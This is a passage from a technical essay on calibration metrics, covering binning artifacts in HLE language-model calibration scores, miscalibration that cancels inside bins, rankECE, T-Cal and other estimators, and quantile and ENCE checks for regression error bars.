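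Errors in the reference answers also raise measured calibration error, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised flawed questions and tested models on both versions. On the revised questions alone, the calibration error of GPT-5.2 fell from 63 to 28 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 70 to 28. On the full set, the errors fell from 45 to 36 and from 56 to 46, so flawed questions accounted for a fifth of GPT-5.2's measured error.

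### Bins and ties when the gap is small

An error of 50 points is far larger than chance could produce, but as models improve, their measured error may approach the level expected from chance alone. In a bin of 100 calibrated answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy that arises by chance is typically 5 points at 50% confidence, 4 at 80% and 3 at 90%. A perfectly calibrated model that gets 80% of HLE-Diamond right, with all its confidences near 80%, would therefore have a measured error of about 4 points.

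Adding questions would not lower the chance value. Each bin always holds 100 answers, so doubling the number of questions doubles the number of bins and leaves the noise in each one unchanged. Lowering the chance value requires larger bins, or subtracting the expected noise as the debiased estimator does.

Answers with the same confidence make this worse, because sorting by confidence can't order them. Suppose a model states 90% for all 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Taken as one group, the answers have no calibration error. But the rule splits them arbitrarily into ten bins, the share of right answers varies from bin to bin, and the score comes out at almost 3 points.

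That arbitrary order can also be related to which answers are right. If 200 answers at 90% consist of 100 in mathematics, of which 80 are right, and 100 in biology, all right, the group is calibrated overall. If the file lists mathematics before biology and the sort keeps that order, each subject fills a bin and the score is 10 points. If the file mixes the subjects, the score is usually a few points. The difference between subjects matters, but it is a question of adaptivity, and a consistency score should not depend on the order of the file.

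Equal-width bins keep tied answers together but have trouble at the edges. Han and colleagues use ten such bins for their calibration curves, and an answer of exactly 90% lies on the border between two of them. Consider 900 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 300 | 80% |
| 90% | 300 | 95% |
| 95% | 300 | 95% |

If the answers at 90% confidence go into the lower bin with those at 85%, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 87.5%, and the RMS error is zero. If they go into the upper bin, the error is 3.5 points. Grouping answers by their exact stated confidence gives an error of 4.1 points. This grouping seems best when a model uses only a few round numbers, since each number then has enough answers without merging.

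The bin size matters more for small test sets. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests language models on 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Each model writes a proof and states its confidence, and a panel of three AI verifiers accepts or rejects the proof. The benchmark uses HLE's calibration measure with bins of 40 instead of 100. With these bins, a calibrated model whose confidences are all near 15% would score between 5 and 6 points by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.3 at one reasoning setting, where the panel accepted 15.6% of its proofs, so this result is compatible with perfect calibration. It scored 10.8 at the setting above and 11.7 at the setting below. If HLE's code ran unchanged, it also left out the last bin, which holds the 78 proofs with the highest stated confidence, a fifth of the data.

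Most direct tests of the binning use image classifiers. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) ranked the same networks by many different calibration scores and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement averaged 0.59 for scores with equal-size bins and 0.37 for scores with equal-width bins, so networks that differ by a few points can swap ranks when the score changes. The gaps for language models on HLE are still larger than that, at 20 to 50 points.

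### A low score does not separate right answers from wrong ones

A model that always states its average accuracy has no calibration error, apart from chance, but like the blood pressure model that gave every patient the same standard deviation, it can't tell anyone which answers to trust. Compare two models that each answer 1,000 questions and get 500 right:

| | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
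| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 90% for 500 answers (450 right), 10% for the other 500 (50 right) | 0 | 0.90 |

The last column shows the additional measure needed, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For model B, the right answer is at 90% and the wrong one at 10% in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of such pairs, and the two tie in another 18%, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. A model that always states the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.5.

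The AUROC can't replace the calibration error, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that states 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong has a perfect AUROC of 1, even if it is wrong most of the time. The Brier score reflects both calibration and order, since it adds a noise term p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy at each stated confidence, to the squared calibration error. The noise term averages 0.25 for model A and 0.09 for model B.

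Han and colleagues found that o3 appeared to be much better calibrated than its predecessors, with a calibration error of 34 compared with 83 for o1. They then replaced each model's confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100. This gave o3 an error of 36, not significantly different from 34, while the other models' own confidences gave larger errors than random ones. The confidences o3 stated were spread almost evenly over the whole range, and its accuracy did not visibly rise with confidence. Much of its improvement therefore came from stating lower confidence on a test where most answers are wrong.

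The models of May 2026 also compare poorly with random confidences. Uniformly random confidences give a model with accuracy a an error of √(1/12 + (0.5 − a)²), which is about 29 points at 46% accuracy and 39 at 24%. (Han and colleagues' figure of 36 for o3 is below the 41 that this formula gives, which the omitted last bin would partly explain.) All five models in the table have larger errors than random confidences would give them. Among the top ten models on the current board, only the second-placed one, with an error of 20 at 46.5% accuracy, clearly does better than random.

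In the theorem-proving test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest errors, between 1.7 and 2.5, but it also proved the least. The verifiers accepted about 2% of its proofs, and a model that stated 2% every time would have an error of about 2 by chance. *TCSAlgBench* likewise notes that these errors are consistent with a stated confidence close to the low acceptance rate and do not show that the model can identify its rare accepted proofs.

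Scale Labs interprets the early results, with calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%, as strong evidence of confabulation, the confident invention of false answers. I think this was reasonable for the early models, whose answers were mostly wrong and whose confidence was high. But calibration error is not well suited to measuring confabulation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that always gives a false answer with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible error of 100.

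### How the confidence is elicited

The wording of the prompt can change a model's calibration error without changing its accuracy. Han and colleagues tested o3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. It got 97% right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, for a calibration error of 24. When they also asked it to explain its confidence score, its average confidence rose to 90% and the error fell to 9, mostly because it no longer stated confidences below 50%. Its accuracy stayed the same, and it still did not give the explanation. The change made no difference to the other three models, which already stated 99 or 100%. This result comes from one model on one easy test, so we can't tell from it how much a different prompt would change the results on HLE.

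Resampling estimates a model's confidence without asking for it, by putting the same question to the model many times and using the share of matching answers. Han and colleagues mention evidence that this is better calibrated on short factual questions, but it takes 100 times as much computation, which they found too much for hard reasoning tests.

Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)* compares several ways of getting a confidence on HLE, using second-hand results compiled from January 2026. Stated confidence has an ECE of 0.656 and an AUROC of 0.614. Two methods based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words start with an ECE of about 0.69, which temperature scaling reduces to about 0.43. The best method, HTC, has an ECE of 0.031 but an AUROC of only 0.644. Almost all of its improvement over stated confidence is in the average level of the confidences, with very little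 in telling right answers from wrong ones.

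## Miscalibration that cancels inside the bins

A binned score can also be much too low. If a model's probabilities are too high for some predictions in a bin and too low for others, the errors cancel in the bin's average, and collecting more test data doesn't help. In the worst cases, a model can be wrong by 20 percentage points on every prediction and still pass a ten-bin check.

### A classifier that is wrong everywhere

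Chatterjee and Barber construct such a model, a yes-or-no classifier whose predictions lie evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Over a narrow range of predictions the true frequency of the event is 0.2 above the stated probability, over the next range it is 0.2 below, and so on. In their illustration this cycle repeats 25 times, so each range is only 0.012 wide. The first four are:

| Stated probability | True frequency |
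| --- | --- |
| 0.200–0.212 | 0.400–0.412 |
| 0.212–0.224 | 0.012–0.024 |
| 0.224–0.236 | 0.424–0.436 |
| 0.236–0.248 | 0.036–0.048 |

If the event is a disease, patients with a stated risk of 21% have an actual risk of 41%, and patients with a stated risk of 22% have an actual risk of 2%. The gap is always 0.2 in size, so the mean squared gap is 0.04.

With the usual ten equal-width bins between 0 and 1, the bin from 0.3 to 0.4 covers four whole cycles and a sixth of another. The gaps cancel over the whole cycles, and the remaining sixth leaves an average gap of 0.8 percentage points. The other five bins that contain predictions have average gaps of the same size. The reliability diagram therefore looks almost perfect, and the ECE converges to 0.008 instead of 0.2 as the test set grows.

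Other sets of ten bins do only somewhat better. Wherever a bin's edges are, the miscalibration cancels over each whole cycle inside it, so only the remaining partial cycle adds to the measured gap. Chatterjee and Barber use this to prove that K bins can't give a mean squared gap above 0.04 × K/25. For ten bins the limit is 0.016, or 40% of the true value. Equal-width bins give only 0.00006.

### Why binning lowers the error but raises the estimate

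The previous sections described binned scores that were too high. Binning can also make the error look smaller, and this effect comes from a different step.

Write r for the gap between the true frequency and the stated probability at a given prediction. As with residuals, the mean square of the gaps in a bin is the square of their average plus their variance. With unlimited data, therefore,

binned squared error = true squared error − Σₖ pₖ · Var(r in bin k),

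where pₖ is the share of predictions in bin k. The variance is zero only if the gap is constant throughout the bin. Otherwise binning lowers the error.

A finite sample then adds noise. With n predictions, the average measured value is about

measured squared error = binned squared error + (1/n) · Σₖ σₖ²,

where σₖ² is the variance of the residuals in bin k and the sum covers the bins that contain predictions. The added term is the upward bias that made the simulated image classifier look miscalibrated. Wide bins make the subtracted term large, and numerous bins make the added term large.

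The next table shows the results of these formulas for 2,000 predictions from the oscillating classifier, with equal-width bins from 0.2 to 0.8. All scores are root mean squares in percentage points, and the true error is 20.

| Bins | Score with unlimited data | Typical score with 2,000 predictions | Typical score of a calibrated model with the same predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
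| 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 20 | 21 | 7 |
| 500 | 20 | 29 | 23 |

With 25 bins, each bin contains exactly one cycle, so the classifier gets the same score as a calibrated one. Fifty bins work perfectly only because their edges coincide with the points where the gap changes sign. If we moved every edge by a quarter of a cycle (0.006), each bin would be half too high and half too low, and the score would drop to zero again. With 500 bins, even a calibrated model scores more than 20.

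Someone who knew the length of the cycle could choose good bins, but in practice nobody knows it. Chatterjee and Barber simulated the same classifier with 100 cycles. Scores computed with ten bins, or with the square root of the sample size as the number of bins, stayed far too low even in large samples. Scores computed with one bin per ten predictions had a bias that did not go away.

### Numerical predictions and the limit of 303 bins

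Miscalibration can also cancel inside the bins when a model forecasts numbers, giving a whole distribution for each outcome. The probability integral transform (PIT) replaces each outcome with the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below it. If the forecast is a bell curve centered on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 23 °C, the PIT value is 0.93. For a calibrated model, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their forecasts, and likewise for every other tenth. A histogram of PIT values is therefore a binned check, and every bar should have the same height.

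This check pools all the forecasts, so it tests only average calibration. A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes would pass it.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out how many bars the histogram should have. The example is a model whose PIT values have the density

q(v) = 1 + 0.2 · cos(2π · 50 · v),

which rises 20% above the even density and falls 20% below it in 50 cycles between 0 and 1. The calibration error here is the area between this density and a flat line, about 0.127. In a histogram with N bars, the error shrinks to roughly

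0.127 · |sin(πx) / (πx)|, with x = 50/N.

The error that remains after binning is zero for 10, 25 or 50 bins, because each bin then covers a whole number of cycles. The cube root of the sample size is a reasonable number of bins for estimating an ECE, and for 5,000 outcomes it is about 17. About 2% of the error remains with 17 bins, compared with about 96% with 303.

Narrower bars lose power for another reason. Kipnis measures a test by its risk, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss, so a risk of 1 is no better than guessing. For the best possible test against the hardest fault of a given size ε, the risk depends on a signal-to-noise ratio of about

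u = nε² / √(2N).

Every increase in N lowers this ratio, because the same n outcomes have to fill more bars. With 5,000 outcomes and ε = 0.127, the risk is about 0.1 at 303 bars and 0.7 at 5,000. If we fix the acceptable risk, we can solve for the largest number of bars:

N_max = n²ε⁴ / (8z²).

For a risk of 0.1, z is 1.645, which gives the limit of 303. In Kipnis's simulation of the example, with 1,000 repetitions, the test lost power with too few bars because the error cancelled, and with too many because of noise.

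With 303 bars, each bar holds about 16 outcomes. The fault changes a bar's expected count by at most 3, less than the chance variation of about 4, so no single bar is convincing evidence of it. The test instead adds up the squared deviations of all the bars, after subtracting what chance would contribute to each.

The limit is very sensitive to its inputs. With 500 outcomes instead of 5,000, it falls from 303 bars to 3. We also can't use the formula to check whether 303 bars are enough, because it doesn't include the number of cycles. If the density had 500 cycles instead of 50, the limit would still be 303, but only about 17% of the error would remain after binning. The formula gives the finest histogram we can use for a chosen ε, but the fault could be finer than that.

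### No test finds every fault

One might try to solve this with a cleverer test that needs no bins. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, prove that no such test works for every model. Let ξ = 1 mean that a test raises the alarm, and consider all tests that give a false alarm for a calibrated model with probability at most α. For every sample size n,

inf over tests ξ, sup over P, of P(ξ = 0) ≥ 1 − α.

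Here P ranges over all data distributions in which the gap is a continuous function of the prediction and the calibration error is at least 0.1, counting the gaps for both classes. Whichever test we choose, some badly miscalibrated model passes it about as often as a calibrated one does. A test with a 5% false alarm rate misses that model about 95% of the time, so it does roughly as well on that model as ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

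The proof uses a large family of faulty models. In model i, the true frequency follows the stated probability except between 0.25 and 0.75, where it oscillates around it with a frequency proportional to i. Now pick one of M such models at random and draw the data from it. An outcome that is more likely under one oscillation is less likely under another, so averaging over all M models nearly cancels the differences from a calibrated model. Lee and colleagues show that the average squared likelihood ratio, which would be exactly 1 if the data gave no information, is

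1 + ((13/12)ⁿ − 1) / M.

For any n, we can bring this as close to 1 as we like by choosing a large enough M. A test then can't distinguish the random faulty model from a calibrated one, so it must miss at least some of the individual models in the family.

Estimating the size of the error is impossible in the same sense. The first section gave the result that Chatterjee and Barber adapted, in which every estimator is off by about one eighth for some distribution. In symbols, for an estimator Ê of the mean squared gap and predictions that fill an interval around c,

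sup over P of |E[Ê] − E[r²]| ≥ c(1 − c)/2,

whatever the sample size. The proof compares two situations. In one, a calibrated model makes predictions near 0.5, and the error is zero. In the other, we draw a billion cases from the first situation once, freeze their outcomes, and sample the test data from this list. Each prediction on the list now has a fixed outcome of 0 or 1, so a prediction near 0.5 is wrong by about 0.5, and the mean squared gap is 0.25. But a test set of 1,000 cases looks different in the two situations only if it contains the same case twice, which has a probability of at most 0.05%. An estimator must therefore give nearly the same average answer in both, and if the right answers are 0 and 0.25, it is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. Zhao and colleagues used the same trick of freezing outcomes to show that nobody can verify individual calibration.

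### What the theorems leave possible

These results rule out a guarantee for every conceivable model, but they don't show that a check of an ordinary model is unreliable. The miscalibration used in the proofs is very strange. For a test on 100 predictions, Lee and colleagues' argument needs about 300,000 models to force a miss rate of 85%, and the fastest of these oscillates 150,000 times between 0.25 and 0.75.

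If the gap can change only at a limited rate, a large enough error can be detected. For two classes and a gap curve with bounded slope, the smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to n^−0.4, so halving it takes between five and six times as much data. For the full probabilities of ten classes, the exponent is −2/13, and halving the detectable error takes about 90 times as much data.

Lee and colleagues' test, T-Cal, can be used without knowing how smooth the gap is. It computes a debiased score with 2 bins, then 4, 8 and so on, and compares each with the scores that a calibrated model would get. It reports miscalibration if any score is too high, with a stricter threshold at each step to keep the overall false alarm rate at α. In a simulation with a rapidly oscillating gap, tests with a fixed number of bins did not improve as the sample grew, but a test whose number of bins grew with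 the sample detected finer and finer miscalibration.

On real image classifiers, T-Cal's result doesn't always match the usual score, ECE. Lee and colleagues recalibrated two networks on CIFAR-10 with isotonic regression and tested them with T-Cal on 8,000 images. ResNet-50 failed the test with a 15-bin ECE of 0.62%, while VGG-19 passed with an ECE of 1.13%. Cancellation inside the bins could explain this, but so could noise in ECEs this small.

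Lee and colleagues give a rough argument that the gap curves of real neural networks may be smooth if the network is differentiable, the labels contain little noise and the boundaries between classes are regular. They admit that the last assumption is essentially impossible to verify. Decision trees trained on discrete features are more likely to have gap curves that aren't smooth. T-Cal's false alarm rate is still correct for such curves, but the test may miss miscalibration. I think the oscillating classifier is best treated as a warning about coarse bins, since ordinary training seems unlikely to produce 49 regular reversals. One or two reversals within a bin are much more plausible, and they cause the same cancellation.

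The theorems also don't apply to models with few distinct outputs, such as language models that state only round numbers, because we can check each value on its own. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove a kind of converse. Any fitting method that guarantees a small ECE on all data distributions must usually produce a model with at most about n² distinct outputs. Methods with smoothly varying outputs, such as logistic regression, can't have this guarantee.

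### Multiplying the residuals of neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber's own proposal, rankECE, replaces bins with pairs of neighbouring predictions. It rests on an identity about two independent outcomes, Y and Y′, for the same prediction Z:

E[(Y − Z)(Y′ − Z)] = E[r²].

The noise in the two residuals is independent, so it averages out of their product, and only the squared gap remains. For two predictions of 0.6, the product is 0.16 if both events happen, −0.24 if only one does and 0.36 if neither does. These products average to zero if the true frequency is 0.6, and to 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap, if it is 0.8.

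Two outcomes with exactly the same prediction are rare, so rankECE uses the nearest thing available:

1. Sort the predictions Z₁ ≤ Z₂ ≤ … ≤ Zₙ.
2. Multiply each residual by the next one, (Yᵢ − Zᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ₊₁).
3. Add up the products and divide by n.

Gaps of opposite sign no longer cancel, because the product of two negative gaps is positive. In the oscillating classifier, each range holds about 40 of the 2,000 predictions, so only 49 of the 1,999 neighbouring pairs have gaps of opposite sign and contribute a negative amount on average. The expected score is 0.038, close to the true value of 0.04.

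On average, rankECE is never above the true squared error, and it is zero only if the model is calibrated. It underestimates that error by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of the gap, the sum of all its rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. If the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises, V is at most 2, so the shortfall is at most 3/n. For the oscillating classifier, V is up to 20. When there are many more cycles than predictions, neighbouring predictions fall in unrelated parts of the cycle and rankECE goes to zero, as the impossibility results imply.

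Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four pretrained sentiment classifiers, which estimate the probability that a product review is positive. They took 50,000 Amazon reviews, drew samples of 100 to 10,000 from them, and repeated each draw 100 times. As the reference they used a debiased binned estimate from all 50,000 reviews. They compared rankECE with the ordinary binned score for four choices of the number of bins:

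- With n/20 bins, the score was persistently too high. Each bin holds about 20 reviews however large the sample is, so the noise never shrinks.
- With 10 bins, the score was accurate for two of the classifiers and inconsistent for the other two.
- With √n bins, it gradually approached the reference as the sample grew.
- With n to the power 1/3, it was still noticeably off for those other two classifiers.

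For all four classifiers, rankECE was substantially closer to the reference, and results on Yelp reviews were similar. The main benefit in this experiment is not having to choose a number of bins. The experiment is not evidence that real classifiers have fine oscillations, because the reference is also a binned estimate and would average out any oscillations finer than its bins.

Finer resolution reduces statistical power, as it does for Kipnis's histogram. With 10,000 predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, a calibrated model exceeds a rankECE of 0.003 only 5% of the time, so an error has to reach about 5.5 percentage points before the test has much chance of detecting it. For the debiased score with 15 bins, the error only has to reach about 1.3 points. A model with a smooth error of 3 points would therefore usually fail the 15-bin check and pass the rankECE check. It seems sensible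 to run both.

Chatterjee and Barber also compare rankECE with a kernel test that examines every pair of predictions. The two had similar power, but on 500 predictions rankECE took about 0.025 milliseconds and the kernel test about 60. However, rankECE has to sort the predictions, which works when each one is a single probability, but a full list of probabilities for ten classes has no natural order.

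### Scores that are easier to estimate

Another response to the theorems is to replace the ECE with a quantity that can be estimated accurately from finite data without assumptions. Rossellini and colleagues compare two such scores.

**Distance from calibration** is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

dCE = inf over calibrated g of E|g(X) − f(X)|.

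**Cutoff calibration error** looks for the range of predictions with the largest net error:

Cutoff = sup over intervals I of |E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}]|.

For each interval, this is the average gap multiplied by the share of predictions that fall there. The estimate applies the same formula to the test data for every interval.

Neither score is ever larger than the ECE, and both can be much smaller. Rossellini and colleagues give an example where the two scores differ, and we adapt it here to weather forecasting. Suppose it rains on 75% of days. A model that always predicts 75% is calibrated. Another model predicts 74% on every rainy day and 76% on every dry day. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 75% would carry it on every dry day and no rainy day. The table compares this forecast's scores with those of the oscillating classifier.

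| | ECE | Cutoff calibration error | Distance from calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain forecast of 74% or 76% | 0.385 | 0.195 | at most 0.01 |
| Oscillating classifier | 0.20 | 0.004 | at most 0.006 |

The rain forecast's distance from calibration is tiny, because changing every prediction by one point would make it calibrated. A tiny distance is reasonable if we think a small change in the predictions should make only a small difference to the score. But the forecast leads to the wrong decision every day, so people who act on a threshold can't rely on a small distance from calibration.

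For a decision with a fixed threshold and fixed losses for false alarms and misses, Rossellini and colleagues prove that no monotone adjustment of the predictions, one that only rises or only falls, can reduce the average loss by more than twice the cutoff calibration error. The ECE gives a stronger guarantee that covers every possible adjustment.

For the oscillating classifier, cutoff calibration error is only 0.004, so a better monotone adjustment could reduce the expected loss by at most 0.008. To do much better, a doctor would need a rule that switches decisions every 1.2 percentage points of predicted risk. Rossellini and colleagues consider such rules unrealistic, because nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. I agree for decisions based on a threshold, but the argument is less satisfying for a patient who wanted to know the risk itself and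 hears "22%" when it is actually 2%.

The proven error margin for the cutoff score is also too wide to be useful in practice, at 0.22 for 10,000 predictions and 95% confidence. The typical error is far smaller, since a calibrated model with evenly spread predictions scores only about 0.007 by chance with that many predictions. An analyst can estimate the chance score by simulation, as for the ECE.

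Isotonic regression and Platt scaling are both common ways to recalibrate a model, but only isotonic regression is guaranteed to reduce cutoff calibration error toward zero for any data distribution. When it is fitted on n examples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the predictions, and Rossellini and colleagues construct an example in which it leaves the model miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no logistic curve has the right shape to correct the predictions.

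### Held-out estimates

Berta and colleagues designed V-ECE to avoid the upward bias of binned scores, but it still estimates the ECE. It takes the sign of each gap from a curve fitted to other data, so on average it can underestimate the ECE but not overestimate it.

The curve replaces the bins, so gaps can still cancel if it is too coarse. Where the curve has the wrong sign, the gap is subtracted instead of added, which lowers the total by twice the size of the gap. For the oscillating classifier, a curve with the right sign for 75% of the predictions would give an estimate of 0.10 instead of 0.20. A smooth curve that misses the cycles gets about half the signs right and gives an estimate near zero. V-ECE uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and can follow fairly irregular patterns if there is enough data.

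Berta and colleagues prove that no estimate of the ECE is right on average, even in the simplest setting. V-ECE tends to underestimate it, so a high value is evidence of miscalibration, allowing for sampling noise, but a low value may only mean that the curve failed to detect it. The method can also separate the parts of the ECE due to overconfidence and underconfidence, which a single binned score mixes together.

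V-ECE needs neither bins nor a sorted list, so it also works for the full list of class probabilities, unlike rankECE. On tasks with more than two classes and known true errors, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators that Berta and colleagues compared.

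## Random error bars and object-detector boxes

Errors cancel most easily when the whole test set forms a single group. A common check for numerical predictions groups the data this way, and a model can pass it with error bars drawn at random.

### The quantile check

A model that forecasts a whole distribution also states its quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call a model calibrated if this holds at every level. If F_X(y) is the stated probability that the outcome for input X is at most y, the condition is

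P(Y ≤ F_X⁻¹(p)) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

To test calibration, one picks levels such as 10% and 20% and finds the share of outcomes in the whole test set that fall below their own forecast's quantile at each level. If the forecasts are calibrated, a plot of these shares against the levels should follow the diagonal. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between the shares and the levels. The plot is a cumulative version of the PIT histogram from the previous section.

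Kuleshov and colleagues also use the check to recalibrate the model. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below their predicted 95% quantiles, those values become the new 80% quantiles. The researchers use isotonic regression to fit a rising curve R that maps each predicted level to the observed fraction, and the new forecast is R(F_X(y)). This reduced the score from 0.055 to 0.024 for a network that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph. In a simulation of grocery stores that order stock according to sales forecasts, stores earned $61,690 each with recalibrated forecasts, compared with $60,082 and $60,894 with two other ways of estimating uncertainty.

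A model that always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes passes this check, just as it passes the PIT histogram check. Kuleshov and colleagues point this out and say that forecasts should also be sharp, meaning that their average predicted variance is small.

Statisticians already knew of a worse case. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated days on which the weather has a random state μ and the outcome follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters predict the outcome:

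- The ideal forecaster states exactly this bell curve.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.
- The unfocused forecaster mixes the right bell curve equally with one that is shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, from a 2001 example, is wrong every day. At random, it states a mean that is 0.5 too high, a mean that is 0.5 too low, or a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

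All four forecasters had an essentially flat PIT histogram over 10,000 forecasts. For Hamill's forecaster, outcomes fall too often in the tails of the shifted forecasts and too often in the middle of the wide ones. These errors nearly cancel when the forecasts are pooled, so the share of outcomes below any stated quantile is off by at most 0.32 percentage points.

### Error bars drawn at random

Levi and colleagues showed that the check can also pass error bars that have nothing to do with the errors. Their experiment had four steps:

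1. Draw 50,000 inputs x evenly between 0.1 and 1. For each, draw an outcome from a bell curve with mean x and standard deviation x, so the noise grows with the input.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the outcome.
3. Give each prediction a stated standard deviation drawn at random between 1 and 10, regardless of the input.
4. Recalibrate with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues on 6,000 separate examples, and run the quantile check.

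The error bars start out much too wide, because the true standard deviations are all at most 1 and the stated ones are all at least 1. After recalibration, the plot follows the diagonal almost perfectly, but the stated standard deviations are still unrelated to the true ones.

If the network predicts the mean exactly, we can calculate that recalibration shrinks the stated standard deviations to between 0.19 and 1.92, but the typical error is 0.61 whatever the stated value.

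| Predictions | RMV (stated) | RMSE (observed) | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most confident tenth | 0.28 | 0.61 | 57% |
| Least confident tenth | 1.84 | 0.61 | almost 100% |
| All | 1.17 | 0.61 | 90% |

The 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes overall, but only because the wide intervals contain more than 90% of theirs and the narrow ones contain less. Someone who trusts the narrowest error bars most is relying on the intervals that miss the outcome most often.

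Levi and colleagues also ran the experiment with error bars the network had learned, which matched the true standard deviations almost perfectly. After recalibration, the learned and random error bars had almost the same quantile plots.

### A forecast that passes without recalibration

To rule out the recalibration as the source of the fault, Levi and colleagues give an example that passes the check without any recalibration. It uses the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that it has no variance. Half of its probability lies within a distance γ of the center, and γ is called its width.

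1. The outcome y follows a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for every input.
2. The model draws its own random number z from the same bell curve, independently of y. It then states a Cauchy distribution centered on 0 with width |z|.
3. The stated probability of an outcome of at most y depends only on the ratio y/|z|. It equals F(y/|z|), where F is the cumulative distribution of a Cauchy with width 1.
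4. The bell curve is symmetric, so y/|z| has the same distribution as y/z. The ratio of two independent standard bell-curve draws follows a Cauchy distribution with width 1.
5. The ratio is therefore a draw from F, and any such draw lies below the p-quantile of F with probability p. The forecast passes at every level.

The 50% interval, for example, runs from −|z| to |z|, so it contains the outcome whenever |y| is smaller than |z|. Since y and z are independent draws from the same distribution, this happens exactly half the time overall. But the interval contains the outcome only 8% of the time when z is 0.1, and 95% of the time when z is 2.

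Levi and colleagues note that a similar example exists with Gaussian forecasts, so the heavy tails are not essential, though that example needs a distribution that has no familiar formula.

### Grouping by stated uncertainty: ENCE

Levi and colleagues instead use the binned check from the first section, with N equal-size bins of predictions that have similar stated standard deviations σ. In each bin they compare the RMV, the square root of the average σ², with the RMSE, the square root of the average squared residual. The expected normalized calibration error is the average relative gap:

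ENCE = (1/N) · Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV, summed over the N bins.

Here is an example with three bins.

| Bin | RMV | RMSE | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 30% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 20% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10% |

The ENCE is (30 + 20 + 10)/3 = 20%. Dividing by RMV keeps the predictions with large uncertainty from dominating the score. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2021) uses a related score, the uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which compares the variance with the mean squared error without this division. In this example its gaps are 0.69, 1.76 and 3.36, so more than half of the score comes from the third bin, even though that bin has the smallest relative error.

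The division also makes the ENCE penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the errors are three times as large as stated, the bin's gap is 200%, but if they are a third as large, it is only 67%. The gap has no upper limit when the model is overconfident, but it can't exceed 100% when the model is underconfident. Outliers can therefore raise the score a lot, and *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* cites Pernot's finding that the ENCE is not resistant to them. A single error of 30 stated standard deviations in an otherwise calibrated bin of 100 produces a gap of more than 200%.

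Like the ECE, the ENCE of a calibrated model is above zero by chance, as the next section shows for molecular energies.

With ten bins, the recalibrated random error bars have an ENCE of about 50%, calculated as in the table above. Levi and colleagues also applied their own recalibration, described below, to random error bars. The ENCE stayed high, as it should, because no adjustment of the whole set can make random error bars informative.

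The binned check also shows that Hamill's forecaster is miscalibrated. Its root mean squared error is 1.12 when it states a standard deviation of 1, and 1 when it states 1.3, which gives an ENCE of about 16%. But the climatological and unfocused forecasters get an ENCE of zero, apart from chance, because each always states the same variance (2 and 1.25, respectively), and this equals its mean squared error.

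Chemists have also compared the two kinds of check. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* uses simulated errors whose stated uncertainties no longer match them. The miscalibration area, the area between the quantile plot and the diagonal, does not detect the mismatch, but a plot of RMSE against RMV does.

### Boxes drawn by an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image. Four numbers give the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. Levi and colleagues added a part to an existing detector to predict a standard deviation for each number.

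They first trained the detector on COCO, which has more than 300,000 images of everyday scenes. They then froze it and trained only the new part, so the error bars could not change the boxes. Finally, they recalibrated and checked the error bars on KITTI, a set of images taken on roads. They used about 6,000 images to recalibrate and another 1,500, with 37,000 objects, for the check.

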